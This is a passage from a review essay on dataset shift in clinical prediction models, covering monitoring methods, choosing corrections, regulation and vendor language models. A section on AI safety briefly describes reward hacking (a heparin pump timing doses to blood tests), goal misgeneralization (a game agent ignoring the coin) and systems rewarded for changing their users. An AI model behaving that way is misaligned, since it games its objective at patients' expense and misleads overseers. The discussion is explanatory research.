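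Accuracy was 89.9% in both years because 40 fewer missed cases per 10,000 veterans offset 40 more false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare outcomes anyway, since a score that flagged nobody would have been 96% accurate in 2016 and 97% accurate in 2020. The AUROC also remained stable.

The likely cause of the decline in positive predictive value, also visible in the table, is that the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. Most of that fall appeared among veterans scored in December 2019, whose 90 days ended in March 2020, as the pandemic was beginning. Because the score is a percentile, it flags a tenth of veterans however many of them are at risk. It still identified about 48% of those who went on to have the outcome. If that share had stayed exactly the same, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced the positive predictive value to about 14.4%, which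 accounts for nearly the whole decline. Kolla and colleagues also found large changes in 19 of the model's inputs, such as telehealth use, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift. This fits the simpler explanation that the decline was very largely label shift.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the VA uses the score. The top tenth is still the right group to choose if the VA has enough staff to follow up a tenth of its patients, but the "high risk" label has become less reliable as a description of an individual patient. One VA quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who see a palliative care team, stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. Meanwhile, among the high-risk veterans who had such a visit, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Some of these veterans may have benefited from the visit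 anyway, but the measure no longer described quite the same group.

The letter's advice to monitor accuracy and calibration therefore had mixed results. Accuracy in the strict sense was useless here, but calibration did deteriorate among the veterans with the highest predicted risks, where it matters most. A committee should choose a measure that fits the decision the model informs, such as positive predictive value for an alarm that interrupts people, or sensitivity for a score meant to find everyone who needs help. Plotting the outcome's prevalence beside either measure helps, because a fall in positive predictive value means something different when the disease has become rarer.

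### Monitoring without waiting for outcomes

All of these measures require the patients' true outcomes, which at the VA took three months to arrive. Label-agnostic monitoring avoids the wait by checking a model's inputs or outputs for change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tried it in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025), using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict each day whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks.

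Their monitoring works as follows:

1. Choose two groups of patients to compare, such as those admitted before and after a laboratory change.
2. Run both groups through a model trained on the first and keep only its predicted risks. This replaces 91 inputs, measured over several days, with something much easier to compare.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of predictions and test whether it is larger than chance would produce.
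4. Repeat the test with more and more patients to see how many it takes to detect the shift.
5. For continuous use, compare the latest 14 days of patients with the reference group, and move this window forward one day at a time.

The distance in the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy. Let a and a′ be the predictions for two patients in the first group, and b and b′ those for two patients in the second. Let k be a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical predictions and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

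MMD² = average k(a,a′) + average k(b,b′) − 2 · average k(a,b)

If the groups have the same distribution, patients are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is close to zero.

Subasri and colleagues detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). The shifts came with losses in performance, including a fall of 0.12 in the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. This supports the letter's warning about changes in clinical practice. They found no shift when two hospitals adopted high-sensitivity troponin tests, which is one of the letter's examples of a device problem. They also found no shift from Covid-19 when they pooled the whole pandemic period, but with the 14-day window they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's lockdown. The length of the window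 can evidently determine whether a committee detects a short crisis.

The troponin result is only weak reassurance. A model with 91 inputs may hardly depend on troponin, and a comparison of outputs can miss changes that matter. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) simulated shifts by resampling public medical image collections. Comparing a model's outputs worked well for detecting changes in prevalence, but it caught fewer than 5% of changes in the balance of men and women in chest X-rays, and only 25% of scanner changes in sets of 250 mammography exams. Comparing image features caught at least 80% of those scanner changes with every feature extractor except the crudest. It was worse than comparing outputs at detecting changes in prevalence, and they recommend using both comparisons.

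Neither method can reliably detect concept shift. If the same fever comes to indicate a virus instead of a bacterial infection, and patients' readings are distributed as before, the model's inputs and outputs look the same and only the outcomes differ. In practice, something else usually changes too. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found an example in twelve years of records from a Boston hospital. The data formed two clusters, one from before the switch to ICD-10 diagnosis codes and one from after, and the performance of models that predicted death in the hospital clustered the same way. This is direct evidence that the coding change the letter warns about can harm a model. However, it is one abrupt event in twelve yearly batches of data, so it is weak evidence of how well such monitoring would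 predict smaller losses.

False alarms are another difficulty. A test with the usual 5% threshold, run daily, will raise a false alarm on about 18 days a year for each model if nothing changes. A stricter threshold of 1%, which worked best in Toronto, reduces this to about four. Even a real shift may be harmless, since patients can change without the model getting worse. Finlayson and colleagues ask for monitoring that flags shifts "that lead to deterioration in model performance", and a method that doesn't use outcomes can't identify those shifts by itself.

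### Choosing the correction

Once a committee knows that a model has deteriorated, it has to decide how much of the model to change. Recalibration is enough when the model still ranks patients well but its risk estimates are too high or too low. For pure label shift, the exact correction is to multiply a patient's old odds of disease by the ratio of the new odds in the population to the old ones. In the earlier example, a positive test meant a 47% risk, or odds of 80 to 90 (0.89), when 10% of patients were ill. When prevalence falls to 2%, the ratio is (2/98)/(10/90), or 0.18. The patient's odds become 0.16, a risk of 14%, which matches the result from counting the patients.

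The usual methods of recalibration keep patients in the same order, so they can't fix a model that has begun to rank them badly. As Kolla and colleagues note, these methods may not help with a percentile score like the VA's either, because the same patients stay in the top tenth. Moving the threshold would be the remedy in that case. When the model relies on relationships that no longer hold, it needs retraining or repairs to its input data. A fall in AUROC is a useful hint of this, though it can also mean that the new patients are harder to tell apart.

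The wrong correction can make matters worse. After the mammography update, an automatic correction that treated the AI's extra recalls as a sign of more cancer would have raised every woman's estimated risk and led to even more recalls. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that changes in images and changes in prevalence can affect a model's outputs in much the same way, so it may not be possible to tell from the outputs alone which correction is right.

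They solve this by testing one explanation at a time. When they detect a shift, they estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resample the reference images to match it. If the new images look like the resampled set, prevalence explains the shift. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed, and a second comparison of outputs shows whether prevalence has changed as well. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. These shifts were simulated, and the method has no category for concept shift, so a hospital should treat the result as a lead to investigate.

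In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) conclude from their experience with eye scans that the extent and nature of the loss in performance should guide the correction more than its source. Kolla and colleagues likewise suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. The size of a shift is a sensible guide to how much effort a correction deserves, but the cause should guide the choice of correction first where a hospital can establish it. A large fall in prevalence may need only recalibration, while a small change in a scanner may need more.

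Retraining has its own risks, including catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from old data as it adapts to new data. In Toronto, the more Subasri and colleagues tuned a model on data from community hospitals, the worse it did at academic ones. They got the best results by updating on the most recent 60 days of data, while longer training periods led to forgetting and overfitting. But a model retrained on two months of pandemic data may do poorly outside that period.

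They report that updating the model whenever they detected a shift raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it alone. This figure is very hard to believe. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the original model's AUROC would have had to fall to 0.56, close to guessing, and it had been between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. Such a large drop would also be hard to reconcile with their failure to detect any shift over the pandemic as a whole. Updating may well have helped, but their study does not provide a usable estimate of how much.

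### The cost of looking

Ong and colleagues argue that medicine lacks a systematic science of retraining. Retraining requires working out what changed, collecting and labeling new cases, and checking that the updated model still works for the old ones. They suspect that researchers have little incentive to do this, because funders and journals seem to prefer new models. Hospitals also lack good tools for measuring the effects of AI. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), a report from a summit held by the journal JAMA calls for better ones, similar to those that track drug safety.

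The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a warning from the scholar Price that rushed care, most common in poorly funded settings, leaves little room for careful oversight. Price suggests giving clinicians narrow, clearly defined duties for now, and eventually evaluating AI systems as tools that can work safely without constant supervision. Automated monitoring would reduce the staff's workload but needs data from many patients. The Toronto system worked best when it tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time. A small hospital that admits 50 suitable patients a week would need 20 weeks to reach that number, and a surge like the one in April 2020 would be over by then.

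## Reception, and the same problem in machine-learning robustness and AI safety

In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), Azizi, Culp and colleagues at Google developed image models for six tasks, such as identifying skin conditions and predicting breast cancer, and tested each model on a second dataset from another place or period. They knew of no standard way to measure how far two medical datasets differ, so they described the differences using three categories they credit to Finlayson and colleagues: technology, population and behavior.

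Azizi and colleagues reduced the fourteen questions to ten and marked each one as present, absent or unknown for every task. Only 4 of the 36 entries under technology and population are unknown, compared with 13 of the 24 under behavior, probably because dataset documentation tends to record the country and the scanner but not the doctors' habits. They also contradict themselves on mammography, where they mark a shift in clinical behavior or incentives as present but write elsewhere that such factors are unknown. The behavioral questions seem to suit the letter's intended readers, who work in the hospital, much better than they suit outside researchers.

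Other authors have repeated the Michigan story without its caveats. In *Shift Happens*, an article for Mayo Clinic Platform, Halamka and Cerrato write that Covid-19 changed the demographics of patients and made Epic's sepsis tool "ineffective". *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a 2024 review, gives much the same account of a widely used sepsis alarm. Neither mentions that nobody had compared the alarm's accuracy before and after the change, or that the meaning of a fever had changed.

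Halamka and Cerrato do add some cases from the Mayo Clinic. The clinic asked a vendor to run its stroke detector on CT scans from ten patients known to have had strokes, and it detected only one. Mayo's physicists had cut the radiation dose to a quarter of the industry standard, which changed the noise in the images, and the vendor had not trained its system on such scans. Another algorithm broke when a vendor's minor software release changed the format of some results. These anecdotes are short, but the stroke case is a clearer example of dataset shift than the Michigan case, because the clinic knew the right answers and found a likely cause. The first of the fourteen questions, about data-acquisition devices, would have prompted the check.

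Some papers cite the letter only as a general reference for the fact that hospital data change. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which describes free software for analyzing shifts, cites it this way, then classifies shifts in terms of probability rather than by the letter's categories.

### Sorting by cause and sorting by probability

Rotalinti and colleagues also cite the letter for the general point, but they classify shifts by which probability distribution changes. Their three classes are covariate drift, target drift (a change in P(Y), similar to label shift) and concept drift, and they list clinical causes for each.

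Sorting dataset shifts by probability covers every case, because any change in P(X,Y) must change P(X), P(Y|X) or both. A list of causes can always miss one. The classes also suggest what to measure and how to respond. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that after covariate drift, a model may still rank patients correctly and estimate their risks well enough, while many more patients than before exceed the threshold for treatment. The hospital's main problem is then workload. After concept drift, the model needs updating or recalibration.

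However, the classes are harder to apply than their definitions suggest. Rotalinti and colleagues classify differences between hospitals' definitions of sepsis as target drift, but revised diagnostic criteria as concept drift. They distinguish applying an existing definition differently from changing the definition. A committee whose hospital has just adopted new sepsis criteria could reasonably choose either class.

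One cause can also produce several kinds of shift. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) gives the example of new eligibility criteria for a dataset, which may simultaneously change the inputs, the prevalence and the relation between them. It suggests that such combinations are more common than single shifts. Conversely, a new measuring device and sicker patients can produce the same change in the inputs. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, working out how much each kind of drift contributes to a fall in performance is still an open problem.

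The letter's scheme is therefore better for noticing a change, and the probabilities become useful afterwards, when a statistician has to choose a remedy.

Rotalinti and colleagues also consider the speed and size of a drift, which the letter's categories leave out. They suggest that a small decline in performance over five or ten years can usually wait for routine maintenance, but a large one within days may justify suspending the model. They want manufacturers and hospitals to set thresholds for action in advance, with the exact numbers depending on the clinical context.

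### Where regulators stand

In 2021, the year of the letter, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include monitoring models after deployment and managing the risks of retraining. The FDA and the MHRA have since promoted predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it may make to a model, how it will validate them, and how it will reverse an update that makes the model worse.

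As Rotalinti and colleagues describe it, this guidance makes the manufacturer primarily responsible for monitoring. Regulators don't usually monitor the models continuously themselves, but enforce the manufacturer's duty through audits and rules on surveillance after sale. The letter instead assigns monitoring to clinicians and hospital committees. Patients probably need both, because a manufacturer can compare many hospitals but may not know that one of them has updated its scanners. Rotalinti and colleagues, who write for an MHRA-hosted working group and not for the agency itself, concede that current rules may not cover every risk from drift.

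### Can developers train for stability in advance?

Most of the letter's remedies apply after something has changed, but shift-stable learning is meant to produce a model that the expected changes won't affect. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues say that such algorithms "can often be adopted" when a model moves to a new practice setting or when disease incidence changes, and can often correct for differences in clinical practice.

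The method comes from Subbaswamy, Saria and their colleague Peter Schulam. A developer draws a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and marks the relations that may differ between hospitals. The method then looks for a way to predict the outcome without relying on the marked relations.

Suppose Y is a bacterial infection, A is whether the patient has received a fever-reducing drug, and F is whether the patient has a fever. Infection affects who gets the drug, and both infection and the drug affect fever. An ordinary model learns

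P(Y|A,F) ∝ P(Y) · P(A|Y) · P(F|Y,A)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term, P(A|Y), describes the hospital's prescribing habits. If the developer expects these to change, the stable model leaves that term out:

P(Y) · P(F|Y,A)

In causal inference, this is the probability of infection if somebody had set A regardless of the patient's condition. Removing the drug from the model's inputs would not be enough. The drug lowers fevers, so what a normal temperature indicates about infection would still depend on how many patients receive the drug.

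In an invented example, 10% of patients have an infection, and the hospital gives the drug to 60% of infected patients and 10% of the others. Among patients on the drug, half of the infected and a tenth of the others still have a fever. Of 1,000 patients, 30 infected and 9 uninfected are feverish despite the drug, so the ordinary model correctly estimates that such a patient has a 77% risk of infection. If the hospital starts giving the drug to everyone, 50 infected and 90 uninfected patients will be feverish despite it. The true risk falls to 36%, but the ordinary model still estimates 77%.

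The stable model estimates a 36% risk in both situations. This is exactly right after the change but less than half the true risk before it, because the model leaves out a useful clue. The model also depends on a correct diagram. It has no protection against changes the developer did not anticipate, for instance in how the drug affects fevers.

Finlayson and colleagues cite three papers for these methods, all with Saria as an author, and give no example of a hospital that had adopted any of the methods. A hospital usually can't adopt one by itself, since the vendor trains the model.

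Tests of related methods have been discouraging. These methods try to learn stable relations from several datasets, or to adapt a model to new, unlabeled data. Azizi and colleagues cite a benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in which, under careful evaluation, such methods still faced strong competition from ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on all the training data.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift* (Guo and colleagues, 2022) examined sepsis prediction in intensive care. Among 100 typical patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of whom have sepsis, an ordinary model trained on records from 2008 to 2010 would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have among patients from 2008 to 2010. The paper also compared two models trained on labeled records from 2008 to 2016, one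 with ordinary training and one that also adapted to 1,500 unlabeled records from 2017 to 2019. Both missed about the same number of cases.

Neither comparison directly tested the causal-diagram method, which uses expert knowledge that the other methods lack. The comparisons do show that a method designed for dataset shift may not help in practice. In the sepsis example, the model had also lost little sensitivity, so there was little to recover.

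Azizi and colleagues tried to make models more robust by training them first on ordinary photographs, then on unlabeled medical images, and only then on labeled ones. Their models beat strong conventional ones on a second dataset in all six tasks. But their figures suggest that, for the most part, the models were better in general and not much more resistant to shift. In mammography, for example, their model's AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.725 on the second dataset, while the conventional model's fell from 0.869 to 0.711. The fall was clearly smaller only in detecting cancer in lymph nodes, at 0.08 compared with 0.13.

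The larger benefit came when they retrained on local data. Their models needed between about 1% and 33% of the new site's labeled images to match a conventional model retrained on all of them. This supports the letter's usual advice to retrain and makes it easier to follow.

More recent guidance treats stable models as one option among several. For data that fall into distinct periods, Fernández-Narro and colleagues suggest a pooled model, a separate model for each period or an invariant model, depending on how well each transfers. The letter was too optimistic in saying that methods for training stable models "can often be adopted". A developer who knows which habits are likely to change has good reason to try such a method, but should compare it with ordinary training first.

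### Related failures in AI safety

Researchers in AI safety had studied the same problem for years before the letter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed robustness to distributional shift as one of five practical research problems. The others were avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking (getting a high score without achieving the intended goal), exploring safely, and supervising systems when human attention is scarce.

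Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, applied the list to medicine. They classed distributional shift as a short-term issue, because it already affected diagnostic models, and the other four as long-term issues. Their example of reward hacking is an automated pump for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. If its reward depends on a periodic blood test, the pump might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test and leave the patient's clotting poorly controlled between tests.

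Challen and colleagues also stress that a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence under shift. They recommend that a system withhold its prediction when it detects unfamiliar data, a remedy missing from the letter's table. Like label-agnostic monitoring, this remedy would not help with pure concept shift.

The letter's supplement cites neither of these works. Both address the same problem as the letter, but there is no need to suppose influence in either direction.

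AI safety researchers also study a failure called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable after a shift but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped skillfully to the end, often ignoring the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training the agent had always found the coin at the end of the level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

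The hip-fracture model had learned a similar shortcut, but without it the model performed about as well as guessing. A fall in AUROC would reveal that loss of accuracy. A capable agent with the wrong goal could still score well on tests of skill, so evaluators would also have to check which goal it was pursuing. Most of the systems in the letter only predict or classify, so they can't competently pursue a wrong goal. The distinction would matter more for a system that chose treatments or carried out tasks by itself.

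Some systems also cause the shift themselves, which Krueger and colleagues (2020) call auto-induced distributional shift. They were particularly concerned that training could reward a system for changing its users or surroundings in ways that make its task easier. The letter's last question, whether an AI system has changed its users' behavior, touches on the same subject. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues had already warned in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) that a new algorithm may change clinical practice and, with it, the data the algorithm receives.

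A hospital's risk model can change the outcomes used to evaluate it, even without any incentive to do so, because doctors act on its predictions. In an example from Challen and colleagues, a model predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, so doctors give them palliative care instead of trying to cure them. The patients then die sooner, and the prediction appears correct. By contrast, a warning that works can make a model look less accurate. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases, the measured positive predictive value is 20% instead of 40%. Monitoring could therefore favor the harmful model over the useful one. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to record what doctors did in response and, ideally, compare these patients with similar ones whose doctors did not see the prediction.

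### Language models from an outside supplier

Finlayson and colleagues wrote mainly about models with one defined task. Hospitals can now also use general-purpose language models, which answer questions and draft text. Suppliers may change these models at any time. Replacing a model does not change the hospital's patients or records, so P(X,Y) stays the same and the replacement is not dataset shift under the letter's definition or the wider statistical one. Clinicians may still notice the same symptom, which is worse output.

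Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, review some evidence that this happens. In one study, researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a radiology training exam and repeated the questions several months later. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Another found that GPT-4 became worse at following instructions over time. Guan and colleagues suggest that changes meant to improve one ability can weaken others.

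The 25.5% reflects more than changes to the model, because language models can answer the same question differently within minutes. Some of the new answers may also have been better than the old ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figure doesn't indicate how much today's models vary. It does show that a hospital can't assume an evaluation from last year still applies to the current model.

Monitoring software that checks only the inputs would not detect a change of this kind, because the notes and questions are the same as before. A better test is to run the model regularly on a fixed set of cases with known answers, repeating the run several times each day to measure ordinary variation. If the results on the fixed set get worse, the model or its settings have probably changed. If they stay the same while performance on current patients declines, the cause is more likely to be dataset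 shift.

The letter's questions still apply to the second situation. New treatments and terminology can make a language model's knowledge obsolete, which Guan and colleagues call knowledge staleness. This is a form of concept shift, since the right answer to the same question has changed. New note templates or a different patient population can also affect the model's output.

The remedies are less suitable. A hospital generally can't retrain a supplier's model on its own patients' data, though it can give the model current guidelines to consult (retrieval-augmented generation). Finlayson and colleagues also advise committees to compare their patients with the population on which developers built the model, and say that this information is typically available. For a model trained on a vast collection of general text, there may be no such population.

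Change control plans could help if the language model's supplier takes part. A company that builds a medical product on another company's model can't promise to control updates it doesn't make. It can ask for a fixed version, which prevents unannounced changes, but the model's knowledge becomes more outdated the longer the hospital uses that version.
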